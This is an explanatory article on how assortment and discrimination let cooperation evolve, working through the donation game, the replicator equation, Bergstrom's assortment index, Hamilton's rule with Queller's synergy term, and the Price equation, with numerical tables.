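# How assortment and discrimination let cooperation evolve, and why cooperators must find one another

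## Why cooperation loses when partners meet at random

In evolutionary theory, cooperation means accepting a loss so that another individual benefits. Yeast cells release enzymes that the cells around them can use, meerkats keep watch while others forage, and people pay into health and pension schemes that support strangers. Such behaviour puzzles biologists, economists and anthropologists because an individual that takes help and gives none gets the benefit without the loss. It should therefore leave more descendants, or attract more imitators, than the helpers around it, and helping should die out.

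Cooperation can still spread if its benefits go mainly to other cooperators. This may happen through assortment, when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, or through discrimination, when they recognise each other and withhold help from everyone else. A game with two players and two moves is enough to show how cooperation fails without either.

### The donation game

Each player either helps the other or does not. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

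| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 2 | −1 |
| A defector earns | 3 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. So defecting is better by 1 whatever the partner does, yet two defectors get nothing while two cooperators get 2 each. Game theorists call any game with this conflict a prisoner's dilemma. The donation game is the simplest kind because the cost and benefit of each player's choice don't depend on what the other does, so the gain from defecting is always exactly c.

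Hauert writes in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* that it remains largely unresolved whether animals in the textbook cases of cooperation are in a prisoner's dilemma at all. One of his examples is musk oxen, which form a defensive line against wolves although each ox would be safer in the second row. In some cases, the helper also benefits. A meerkat on guard, for instance, sees the predator first and gets a head start on finding shelter. The donation game is best read as the hard case, because the donor gets none of the benefit back.

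### From choosing players to inherited strategies

Evolutionary game theory does not require players to make choices, unlike classical game theory, which studies the moves a rational player would choose. Each individual carries a strategy, plays it against the partners it happens to meet, and receives payoffs that determine how common the strategy becomes.

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, turned this idea into what is now the field's standard equation. They treat payoff as a growth rate. Write x for the frequency of cooperators, meaning their share of the population, and f_C and f_D for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The number of cooperators then grows at the rate f_C, while the population as a whole grows at the average rate f̄. A share rises only if its part grows faster than the whole, so

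dx/dt = x (f_C − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. In words, a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to its present share times the lead of its payoff over the population average. A negative payoff does no harm to the reasoning, since adding the same baseline to everybody's payoff leaves the lead unchanged. And because f̄ is just the average of f_C and f_D, weighted by the two shares, the equation for two strategies becomes

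dx/dt = x (1 − x) (f_C − f_D).

The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change, which is greatest when both types are common and zero when either is missing. The direction depends on the sign of f_C − f_D.

### The same help for everyone

Suppose the population is very large and partners meet at random. Each individual, whatever its type, then meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives help worth xb on average. Cooperators also lose c by helping.

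| Frequency of cooperators | Help received by either type | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Defectors lead by 1 in every row. In general f_C = xb − c and f_D = xb, so the lead is exactly c at every frequency, and the replicator equation simplifies to dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), which does not contain the benefit b. With c = 1, cooperators would fare no better if b were 3,000 than if it were 3, because a larger b raises both payoffs equally.

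W. D. Hamilton, the biologist whose 1964 work founded much of this field, made the argument in terms of genes. Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, retell it this way: help given to random partners does not change the relative fitness of genes, but giving help always lowers the fitness of those who carry the gene for it. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, make the same point by splitting each individual's payoff into the part that comes from its own act and the part that comes from the acts of others. Random grouping makes the second part equal for cooperators and non-cooperators, so their payoffs differ only in the first.

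Their accounts also show when the result doesn't hold, using a game in which the whole group, contributors included, shares a pot equally. Suppose a contribution costs 1 and adds 3 to the pot. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 from its own contribution, more than it put in, so contributing spreads even when groups form at random. In a group of four, it gets back only 0.75, and contributing declines. In the donation game, the giver gets nothing back, so cooperation dies out when partners meet at random.

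Defectors take over even when cooperators start as a large majority, as in a numerical solution in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) that begins with nineteen cooperators for every defector. The equation also has an exact solution, in which the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by the factor e^(−ct) over a time t. With c = 1 and the same starting ratio, the two types are equally common by t = 2.9, and only one individual in a hundred cooperates by t = 7.5.

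Everyone's payoff falls as defectors spread. The population's average payoff is x(b − c), which drops from 2 when all cooperate to 0 when none do. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that this doesn't violate Fisher's fundamental theorem, the classic result that selection raises average fitness. The theorem assumes that each type's fitness is constant, but here it depends on how many cooperators there are. Which type spreads depends on their relative payoffs within a population, not on whether an all-cooperating population would have a higher average payoff than an all-defecting one.

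Cooperators are at a slightly greater disadvantage in a small population, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*) give the defectors' lead in a population of N individuals as c + b/(N − 1), which is again the same at every frequency of cooperators. With our numbers, the lead is 1.3 among 11 individuals and 1.03 among 101.

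### Getting started and holding on

A strategy can invade if it increases from very low frequency in a population that plays another strategy. A common strategy is stable if it keeps rare rivals from increasing. When partners meet at random, almost everyone a rare newcomer meets is of the common type, so both invasion and stability depend on whether the newcomer earns more against the common type than the common type earns against itself. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1, while the defectors earn 0 against each other, so it cannot invade. A lone defector among cooperators earns 3, while the cooperators earn 2 against each other, so it can. Unconditional cooperation therefore cannot invade a population of defectors, and a population of cooperators lasts only until a defector appears and begins to spread.

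Taylor and Jonker use John Maynard Smith and George Price's concept of an evolutionarily stable state, which is stricter than stability under the replicator equation. A population is in such a state if any small group that switches to a different mix of strategies then does worse than the rest. The two conditions agree when there are only two strategies but can differ when there are more. Taylor and Jonker construct a game in which a population returns to a mix that is not evolutionarily stable.

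Other strategies can be stable when common yet fail to spread when rare. One is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose it replaces the unconditional cooperator, and the same two partners play the donation game four times. Two tit-for-tat players earn 8 each, while a defector who meets one earns 3 in the first round and nothing more. Tit-for-tat is therefore stable when common, because a rare defector earns less than the others. When tit-for-tat is rare, it meets only defectors, loses 1 to each of them, and declines in a population that earns 0. Under random meeting, it grows only once it makes up more than a sixth of the population.

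Boyd and Schonmann stress this gap for cooperation in larger human groups, where people may keep contributing only if enough others contributed last time. Such a rule can persist once it is common. But the first few people who follow it are alone among defectors, so they contribute in the first round and get nothing back. If the ancestors did not cooperate, as is likely in many settings, showing that cooperation is stable explains how it lasts but not how it began.

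Chance does little to help cooperation, even in small populations, where a lone cooperator's type can spread by luck. In the model that Nguyen and colleagues use, individuals compare payoffs and sometimes copy each other, and one parameter sets how much the payoffs matter. In a population of eleven, the parameter can be set so low that a defector comparing itself with a cooperator switches 47 times in 100, and a cooperator comparing itself with a defector switches 53 times. Each comparison is then close to a coin toss, but the small bias applies at every step, so a lone cooperator takes over a defecting population only about 0.27 times as often as a lone defector takes over a cooperating one.

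### Changing who meets whom, or who gets help

Cooperation loses because cooperators and defectors receive equal help when partners meet at random and cooperators help indiscriminately. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, still states the general position that selection works against cooperation unless some structure in the interactions improves the cooperators' chances.

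Assortment changes who meets whom. Suppose that half the population cooperates, and that cooperators help everyone they meet. But eight in ten of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, against only two in ten of a defector's. Cooperators now earn 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 and defectors earn 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The cooperators are ahead although nobody has recognised anybody. (The difference between the two chances, here 0.6, is the index of assortment.)

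With discrimination, partners still meet at random, but cooperators choose whom to help. Suppose again that half the population cooperates, but that cooperators recognize each other on sight and help nobody else. A cooperator gains 3 and loses 1 in half of its meetings, for an average of 1 per meeting. A defector receives nothing. Part of the cooperator's advantage comes from losing nothing when it meets a defector, whereas the assorted cooperator in the previous example gave help in every meeting. In reality, cooperators sometimes misjudge who else is a cooperator, which reduces the advantage.

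The literature uses these terms in different ways. Fletcher and Doebeli call both arrangements assortment because cooperators receive more help than defectors in both, which is the condition that matters when help is costly. Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, make finer distinctions. Leaving aside help that repays the helper directly, they list three routes to cooperation: preferential interaction between relatives, information about how a partner is likely to behave, and a genetic link between helping and some trait that others can identify. The first can work purely through who meets whom, while the other two need a cue. Distinguishing the arrangements is useful because they break down for different reasons.

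Random mixing breaks up the clusters in which cooperators meet one another. A teaching model by Paul Smaldino, in the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4*, puts cooperators and defectors on a grid, where each agent plays with its four neighbours and then copies the most successful one if that neighbour did better than it did. The benefit of cooperation is five times the cost, and the two types start in equal numbers at random positions. At first cooperation falls, because scattered cooperators lose to the defectors beside them. Then the few clusters that formed by chance grow until only a few defectors remain. Smaldino also let agents swap places with random others, with a probability of up to 10 per cent at each step. Even a little swapping cut cooperation sharply, and at higher probabilities within that range cooperation could not last. Even without swapping, cooperators rarely increased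 if they began as a scattered 5 per cent of the population, so this kind of assortment helps cooperators who already have others nearby more than it helps the first ones.

Discrimination can survive any amount of mixing as long as each individual keeps its cue. But if defectors come to look like cooperators, they receive help without giving any and again do better than cooperators.

### Offspring or imitators

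Payoff has so far meant growth, which can be genetic or cultural. A high payoff can mean more surviving offspring who inherit the strategy, or more people who adopt it. Taylor and Jonker allowed for both from the start.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof that copying can lead to the same equation. Everyone plays one game with a random partner. Then one individual compares its payoff with that of a random other, and if the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Some comparisons favour the cooperator. A cooperator who met a cooperator has 2 and a defector who met a defector has 0, so the defector may switch. When half the population cooperates, this comparison is as likely as each of the three others, in which the defector is ahead by 1, 1 and 4. The defector's average lead is therefore (1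 + 1 + 4 − 2)/4 = 1, which is again c, and the average is c at any other frequency too.

The proof works only if the probability of copying rises in proportion to the payoff difference. Fontanari shows that other copying rules do not give the replicator equation, even in an infinite population. In the donation game, random meeting still drives cooperation down under these rules, though at a different speed, as long as people copy more readily when the payoff gap is larger.

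Each remedy therefore has a genetic and a cultural form. Offspring that settle near their birthplace will have relatives as neighbours, and people who learn from their neighbours come to share their habits. In either case, cooperators may end up side by side without looking for each other. Discrimination can likewise rest on an inherited scent or on an accent picked up in childhood.

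## How much assortment cooperators need

Cooperators who end up side by side still meet some defectors, and they lose c each time. They come out ahead only if they also meet one another often enough to make up the loss. The index of assortment, written r, compares how often the two types meet cooperators:

r = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

Here P(C|C) is the chance that a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator, and P(C|D) is the chance that a defector's partner is a cooperator. The index is 0 when partners meet at random in a large population, and 1 when each type meets only its own kind. Bergstrom defined the index in this form in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001; journal version 2003).

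### Counting mixed meetings

The two chances are linked, because every mixed meeting involves one cooperator and one defector. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out Bergstrom's derivation, which counts the mixed meetings from both sides. Cooperators have a share x of the population, and each meets a defector with probability 1 − P(C|C). Defectors have a share 1 − x, and each meets a cooperator with probability P(C|D). Both counts cover the same meetings, so

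x(1 − P(C|C)) = (1 − x)P(C|D).

Multiplying out and rearranging gives P(C|D) = x − x[P(C|C) − P(C|D)]. The bracket is r, and therefore

P(C|D) = (1 − r)x and P(C|C) = r + (1 − r)x.

With r = 0.6 and x = 0.5 these come to 0.2 and 0.8, the chances in the earlier example of assortment.

A cooperator receives b from each cooperating partner and always pays c, so it earns b[r + (1 − r)x] − c on average. A defector earns b(1 − r)x. The term b(1 − r)x appears in both payoffs and cancels in the difference:

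f_C − f_D = rb − c.

Cooperators increase if rb > c. The benefit b now matters, because cooperators receive more of it than defectors do.

The same formula explains why cooperators are at a slightly greater disadvantage in small populations, where r is −1/(N − 1) instead of zero when individuals meet at random.

### One partner in three

Suppose that only one individual in a hundred cooperates, with b = 3 and c = 1 as usual.

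| Index r | Cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator | Defector's chance of meeting a cooperator | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.2575 | 0.0075 | −0.2275 | 0.0225 |
| 0.4 | 0.406 | 0.006 | 0.218 | 0.018 |

Cooperators decline at r = 0.25 and spread at r = 0.4, because the threshold is c/b, or one third. A rare cooperator seldom meets other cooperators by chance, so its success depends on r. It loses 1 at every meeting and gains 3 from a cooperating partner, so it breaks even if one partner in three cooperates. That is about enough to match the defectors around it, which earn almost nothing. If the benefit were ten times the cost, one cooperating partner in ten would be enough.

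One in three is still a lot when only one individual in a hundred cooperates, because cooperators have to meet each other about 33 times as often as they would by chance. But few defectors benefit from meeting cooperators. In a population of 10,000 with r = 0.4, about 41 of the 100 cooperators have a cooperating partner and the other 59 help defectors. Those 59 defectors gain 3 each, and the other 9,841 gain nothing.

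If r stays at 0.4, cooperators earn 0.2 more than defectors at every frequency. They take about 23 units of time to grow from 1% to half of the population. When 99% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.982 and defectors earn 1.782, so defectors cannot invade. Tit-for-tat could persist when common but could not spread when rare, whereas a constant r above c/b lets cooperators do both.

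A constant index cannot describe the first cooperator, though. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert point out in *Positive and negative selective assortment* (2025) that it implies a chance of at least r of meeting one's own type, even when no one else of that type exists. The condition applies once there are a few cooperators and something keeps them together.

### From common descent to any common behaviour

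Hamilton derived the condition from genetics in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where r is the probability that the actor and the recipient carry the same gene because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Common descent produces assortment because the relatives of an individual with the helping gene are more likely than average to carry it too.

In his 1979 analysis of games between relatives, Alan Grafen applied the same idea to contests in which animals follow fixed strategies. Because of kinship, an individual has a partner with the same strategy as itself with probability r, and otherwise has a partner drawn at random. Izquierdo and colleagues describe Grafen's model as the first of many variations on this scheme.

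Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza dropped the reference to kinship in *Assortment of Encounters and Evolution of Cooperativeness* (1982). In their model, a fraction m of individuals interact with someone of their own type, for whatever reason, and the rest interact at random. In *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021) give the 1982 model's condition as c < bm and compare it with Hamilton's rule, which has the same form with r in place of m.

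Their model also shows why the rule holds. In the fraction m of meetings that pair like with like, a cooperator gains b − c and a defector gains nothing. In the remaining meetings, both types receive the same help, and the cooperator ends up c behind. The cooperator's average lead is therefore m(b − c) − (1 − m)c, which simplifies to mb − c.

Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza distinguished two sources of assortment. Assortment is passive when the types live in different surroundings and so meet different partners, for example because offspring stay close to their parents. It is active when individuals look over several candidates and pick one of their own type. Passive assortment can keep r roughly constant, but active choice generally cannot, because even the choosiest cooperator can pick another cooperator only if there is one among the candidates.

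Izquierdo and colleagues give formulas for active choice, in which an individual sees k random candidates and takes one of its own type if it can. A cooperator finds a match with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, where x is the fraction of cooperators in the population. With ten candidates and one cooperator in a hundred, this probability is less than 0.1, far below the third that our cooperators need. To reach a third, each would have to see 41 candidates. Once half the population cooperates, a cooperator that sees ten candidates almost always finds a match.

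### An index that changes with frequency

Bergstrom's version covers both sources because r can vary with the frequency x. When every individual has one partner, r equals Sewall Wright's F, the correlation between two partners' types, which geneticists already used. Bergstrom calculated r for relatives under genetic and cultural inheritance and showed how it relates to Hamilton's theory. He then applied it to people who choose partners by imperfect signs of character.

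In that application everyone carries a label, "cooperator" or "defector", which is usually right. Everyone prefers a cooperator as a partner, so those labelled cooperators pair up with each other, and those labelled defectors are left with each other. Suppose the labels are correct for 90% of cooperators and 90% of defectors. The index then varies as follows.

| Share of cooperators | Index r | What happens when b = 3 and c = 1 |
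|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | Cooperators decline |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | Cooperators increase |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | Cooperators decline |

When only one in a hundred individuals is a cooperator, most of those who look like cooperators are mislabelled defectors. When 99 in a hundred are cooperators, most of those who look like defectors are mislabelled cooperators, so even a correctly labelled defector usually gets a cooperating partner. In both cases the labels are a poor guide to who cooperates, and r falls towards zero. Cooperators increase only when they make up between about 8 and 92 per cent of the population. They die out if they start below about 8 per cent, but if they start above it, they settle at about 92 per cent and a minority of defectors persists.

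In Bergstrom's model, a cooperator mislabeled as a defector pairs with others who look like defectors. Sobkowicz changes this one assumption, so that cooperators know their own type and refuse anyone who looks like a defector, even if they look like one themselves. A population of cooperators can then keep defectors out entirely if the labels are accurate enough. But rare cooperators still cannot invade, because the few partners they accept are mostly defectors who look like cooperators.

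In all these cases, the test at a given frequency is still whether rb exceeds c, using the value of r at that frequency. This test relies on the donation game's costs and benefits being separate and adding together. In games whose payoffs do not add, the cooperators' lead can depend on x even when r is constant.

### Groups of more than two

The pot game from the previous section needs a version of the rule for groups. Each contribution costs its maker c and adds b to the pot, so every one of the N members gets b/N from it. Fletcher and Doebeli write e_C for the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's N − 1 partners, and e_D for the average number among a defector's. A cooperator earns e_C b/N from others and b/N − c from its own act, while a defector earns e_D b/N. Cooperators do better if

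e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

In groups of five with b = 2 and c = 1, each contribution returns 0.4 to every member, so a contributor loses 0.6 after receiving its own share. It needs 1.5 extra contributions from others to make up that loss, which matches the formula (5/2 − 1 = 1.5).

| Cooperators among a cooperator's four partners | Cooperators among a defector's four partners | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
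|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Fletcher and Doebeli rearrange the condition into the form of Hamilton's rule. Their r counts the contributor among those who receive its help, so it equals (e_C + 1 − e_D)/N. In the break-even row, r is 0.5 and rb equals c. The index used so far leaves the contributor out and compares only partners, which gives 1.5/4 = 0.375 for the same row. Both describe the same groups, so anyone comparing thresholds from different papers needs to know which index each paper uses.

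#### Weak and strong altruism

The biologist David Sloan Wilson called an act strongly altruistic if it causes the actor an absolute loss, and weakly altruistic if the actor gains, but less than the others do. In the pot game, contributing is strong altruism when b/N is less than c and weak altruism when b/N is greater. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* explains that the two are usually separated because weak altruism can spread in randomly formed groups, while strong altruism needs positive assortment.

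The example above, with a return of 0.4 on a cost of 1, is strong altruism. If b rises to 6, each contribution returns 1.2 to its maker and the altruism is weak. Contributors still do worse than the defectors in their group. In a group with three contributors, everyone gets 3.6 from the pot, but the contributors each put in 1, so they gain only 2.6. Contributors still spread under random grouping, as they did in the earlier group of two, because each gets back more than it put in.

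Fletcher and Doebeli disagree with biologists who conclude that weak altruism is really self-interest. Their counterexample is a population in which every group contains exactly one cooperator. With b = 6, the cooperator earns 0.2 and each of its four companions earns 1.2, so contributing dies out even though the contributor gains from it. Cooperators have no cooperating companions (e_C = 0) while defectors have one (e_D = 1), and no benefit, however large, makes up for that difference. The return on one's own contribution decides the outcome only when groups form at random.

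Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, builds on Fletcher and Doebeli's approach to propose a new definition, under which a cooperative act is altruistic whenever it needs positive assortment between altruists to evolve. Rosas counts weak altruism as genuine altruism. This fits the definition if the help a contributor receives includes its own gift, as in Fletcher and Doebeli's version of r, which is 1/N rather than zero when groups of N form at random. If only the partners' gifts count, weak altruism needs no assortment and falls outside the definition.

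### Help from carriers of another gene

Hamilton's original r measures shared genes, while e_C and e_D measure helpful behaviour. Shared genes and helpful behaviour usually occur together, so Fletcher and Doebeli designed a thought experiment that separates them.

Imagine bacteria that can release an enzyme that helps their neighbours but lowers their own fitness. Either allele A at one place in the genome or allele B at another switches on production of the enzyme, while the alternatives a and b do nothing. Cells with both A and B die. That leaves two kinds of cooperator, Ab and aB, and one kind of defector, ab. An experimenter pairs every Ab with an aB, and every ab with another ab.

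Each cooperator gets help from its partner and earns b − c, while the defectors earn nothing. Both A and B increase until no defectors remain. Yet carriers of A never help one another, and neither do carriers of B.

The two measures can differ widely. If half the cells are ab and a quarter each are Ab and aB, the index for behaviour is 1, because cooperators meet only cooperators. The index for the allele A is −1/3, because no carrier of A has a partner with A, while a third of the non-carriers (the aB cells) do. Yet with our usual payoffs, carriers of A earn 2 each, while non-carriers average 2/3. Putting the allele's index into rb > c would therefore wrongly predict that A declines.

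The example even works for suicidal help. Suppose each cooperator bursts with probability q before reproducing, releasing the enzyme. A cooperator survives with probability 1 − q, and its partner bursts with probability q, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)qb. Fletcher and Doebeli conclude that the alleles spread if this payoff is more than ab cells earn among themselves. A gene that made every carrier burst could not spread this way, because 1 − q would be zero.

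Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial. The experimenter does all the sorting and has to know which cells cooperate. Outside the laboratory, some process would have to bring together cells that behave alike but carry different genes for the behaviour. So the example is better evidence of what the condition requires than of how cooperation usually arises. Cooperation between species is closer to a natural example, because helper and recipient never share a gene pool. A helpful type in one species can spread if it receives sufficiently more help from the other species than its unhelpful rivals do.

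### A new explanation or a new name?

Piter Bijma and Duur Aanen objected in a 2010 comment, *Assortment, Hamilton's Rule and Multilevel Selection*, that existing theory already contained this explanation. The objection has considerable merit. David Queller had shown in 1985 that r in Hamilton's rule can measure the association between an individual's genes and the behaviour of its partners, and Fletcher and Doebeli themselves cite Queller for the formal treatment. On that reading, Hamilton's rule gets the two-allele example right. Carriers of A always receive help and non-carriers receive it a third of the time, and this difference determines the benefit, rather than the sharing of A.

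Fletcher and Doebeli had already answered this in the original paper. They grant that the models are well known and that advocates of each theory may see the argument as fitting into their own, but they object that biologists mistake ways of counting for causes. Inclusive fitness, Hamilton's best-known method, counts the effects of an individual's help on others, weighted by relatedness. The direct method counts the help an individual receives. In the population of 10,000 above, about 41 of the hundred cooperators' gifts go to other cooperators, and the total is the same whether a biologist counts the gifts as they leave or as they arrive. Neither method explains what brought the cooperators together.

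Fletcher and Doebeli's reply (2010) to the comment went further in its title, *Assortment is a more fundamental explanation for the evolution of altruism*. Each side can translate the other's condition into its own terms, so "more fundamental" is hard to defend as a mathematical claim, but it is easier to defend as advice about what to look for. If cooperators must receive more help than defectors, then family life, clustering in space and tit-for-tat are all possible ways this could happen, and researchers have to find out which of them operates. Rosas sides with Fletcher and Doebeli for a related reason: the traits that influence whom individuals meet can evolve along with helping.

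Combining every cause into one number, however, hides how the causes interact. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) criticises Fletcher and Doebeli for overlooking the interaction between relatedness and responsive behaviour. When individuals adjust their help to what their partners do, the effect of relatedness depends on how strongly they respond, so the two effects can't be calculated separately and added. The single number still correctly shows whether cooperation is favoured in a population where the distribution of help has been measured, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if relatedness or responsiveness changed. The wider debate over inclusive fitness continues, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the concept against calls to drop it from textbooks.

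### The same formula in decision theory

Defecting is better than cooperating against any given partner, but under assortment cooperators can still have a higher average payoff. The same pattern appears in a philosophical dispute about rational choice. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey valued an act by averaging the worth of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Brian Skyrms pointed out in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that average payoffs under assortment have the same form. A cooperator's average payoff weights each outcome by the probability of meeting that type of partner given that the individual cooperates, and a defector's uses the probabilities given that it defects.

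Under Jeffrey's formula, a player who believes their partner will probably make the same choice may have reason to cooperate, even if neither can influence the other. Causal decision theorists reject this because they hold that an agent should weigh only what an act causes, and cooperating does not cause the partner to cooperate.

Selection can therefore favour a strategy that no causal decision theorist would choose. When r exceeds c/b, cooperators have the higher value on Jeffrey's formula and spread, although each of them would do better in any single meeting by defecting.

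This does not imply that people in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate. The probabilities in the evolutionary model are frequencies of actual meetings, and nobody in the model chooses a type to get a better partner. In the population with r = 0.4 and one cooperator in a hundred, a cooperator that could defect just once and keep its partner would expect a payoff of 1.218 instead of 0.218. Its gain would not make defection spread, because those who inherit or copy the habit of defecting meet cooperators only six times in a thousand. If they met cooperators as often as cooperators do, P(C|D) would rise to the level of P(C|C), r would fall to zero, and defection would take over.

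## Games in which benefits do not simply add, and the dispute over Hamilton's rule

In the donation game, defecting raises a player's payoff by c whatever its partner does, so cooperators can invade and can keep defectors out once assortment exceeds the same threshold, c/b. In much joint work, the effect of one individual's act depends on what its partner does. Two hunters may bring down an animal that neither could take alone, whereas a second sentry adds little to what the first already sees. Cooperators in such games may need one level of assortment to invade and a different level to keep defectors out, and biologists disagree about whether Hamilton's rule still applies.

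### One threshold to invade, another to last

Game theorists write the payoffs of a general two-player game with four letters:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | R | S |
| A defector earns | T | P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In the donation game, T is b, R is b − c, P is 0, and S is −c.

Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, combines these payoffs with Grafen's scheme, in which a fraction r of meetings pair like with like and the rest are random. The average payoffs are then

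f_C = rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S]

f_D = rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P].

When cooperators are very rare, they earn about rR + (1 − r)S, while nearly every defector meets another defector and earns P. Cooperators therefore invade if

r > (P − S)/(R − S).

When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators earn R. A rare defector meets its own kind with probability r and a cooperator otherwise, so it earns rP + (1 − r)T. Cooperation is stable if

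r > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the donation game, both fractions equal c/b. They differ when the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, is not equal to the gain from defecting against a defector, P − S.

We can call the game with T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 the temptation game, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Cooperators can invade if r exceeds 1/3, but they can keep defectors out only if r exceeds 1/2. We can call the game with payoffs 3.2, 3, 1, −1 the risk game, because defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.2, while cooperating with a defector loses 2. In this game, cooperators need an r above 1/2 to invade, but once they are common, an r above about 0.09 is enough to keep defectors out. At r = 0.4, which lies between the two thresholds in each game, the cooperators' lead over defectors is as follows.

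| Share of cooperators | Lead in the temptation game | Lead in the risk game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.39 |
| 0.33 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | 0.67 |

In the temptation game, cooperators increase when rare and decline when common, so the population settles at one-third cooperators. A higher r raises that share, to about 64 per cent at r = 0.45 and 100 per cent at r = 0.5. In the risk game, cooperators take over if they start above 37 per cent of the population and die out if they start below it. At r = 0.25, the threshold is 74 per cent.

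Outside the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two steps may need no assortment. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* (Iyer and Killingback, 2020) analyses two such cases. In the snowdrift game, two people stuck in a car both get home if either of them shovels, and they split the work if both do. Digging alone beats staying stuck, so diggers can invade even when people meet at random. If getting home adds 3 to a person's payoff and clearing the road alone subtracts 1, the population settles at 80 per cent diggers under random meeting, and everyone digs once r exceeds 1/6.

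In the sculling game, two people share a rowing boat that goes much further if both row than if only one does. Without assortment, rowing is stable once common but cannot spread when rare. For one set of payoffs, rowers in a randomly mixing population must begin as more than half of it to spread. A quarter is enough when r = 0.2, and any small number is enough when r exceeds 1/3.

### Queller's extra term

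Queller proposed in 1985 to keep Hamilton's b and c and add a term for synergy, the extra effect that appears only when both partners cooperate. Let c be what a cooperator loses against a defector (P − S), and b what a defector gains from a partner's cooperation (T − P). If the two effects simply added, two cooperators would each earn b − c more than two defectors. The synergy d is whatever they earn beyond that, and it equals R − S − T + P. As van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it, with slightly different symbols, cooperation increases if

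rb + r₁₁d > c, where r₁₁ = r + (1 − r)x.

The second coefficient, r₁₁, is the chance P(C|C) that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. It multiplies d because a cooperator receives the synergy only when both cooperate. Unlike r, r₁₁ rises with the share of cooperators, from r when they are rare to 1 when everyone cooperates.

Both thresholds follow from this condition. In the temptation game, c = 1, b = 4 and d = −1. Rare cooperators need 4r − r > 1, so r must exceed 1/3, and common ones need 4r − 1 > 1, so r must exceed 1/2. In the risk game, c = 2, b = 2.2 and d = 1.8, and the same steps give thresholds of 1/2 for rare cooperators and 0.09 for common ones. Cooperators therefore need a higher r when common than when rare if d is negative, and a lower r if d is positive.

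### The Price equation and a rule that cannot fail

Many biologists who use Hamilton's rule think it needs no extra term. Their argument starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Give each individual a score p, which in the simplest case is 1 if it carries a certain gene and 0 if it doesn't, and write w for its number of offspring. The change in the average score from parents to offspring satisfies

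w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp),

where the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. The last term averages the differences between parents and their offspring, with larger families counting for more, and it is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly. Suppose half the parents carry the gene, and carriers have three offspring each while the others have one. The covariance is then 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the gene's share rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters. Counting heads gives the same answer. The equation is a piece of bookkeeping that holds for any two generations, whatever caused the differences in offspring.

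*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* shows how to get from there to rb > c. Write q for the score of an individual's partner, and fit the formula

w = α − cp + bq + error

to the population by least squares, which means choosing α, b and c to make the squared errors as small as possible in total. Substitute the formula for w in the Price equation. The errors drop out, because least squares leaves them uncorrelated with p, and if offspring copy their parents the result is

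w̄Δp̄ = (rb − c)Var(p), with r = Cov(p, q)/Var(p).

The gene therefore increases exactly when rb > c, in any game. But b and c are now slopes fitted to a population, and nobody need ever pay c or receive b. Fitting the formula to the temptation game with r = 0.4 gives these values:

| Share of cooperators | Fitted c | Fitted b | rb | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 3.71 | 1.48 | increase |
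| 0.33 | 1.43 | 3.57 | 1.43 | hold steady |
| 0.99 | 1.71 | 3.29 | 1.32 | decline |

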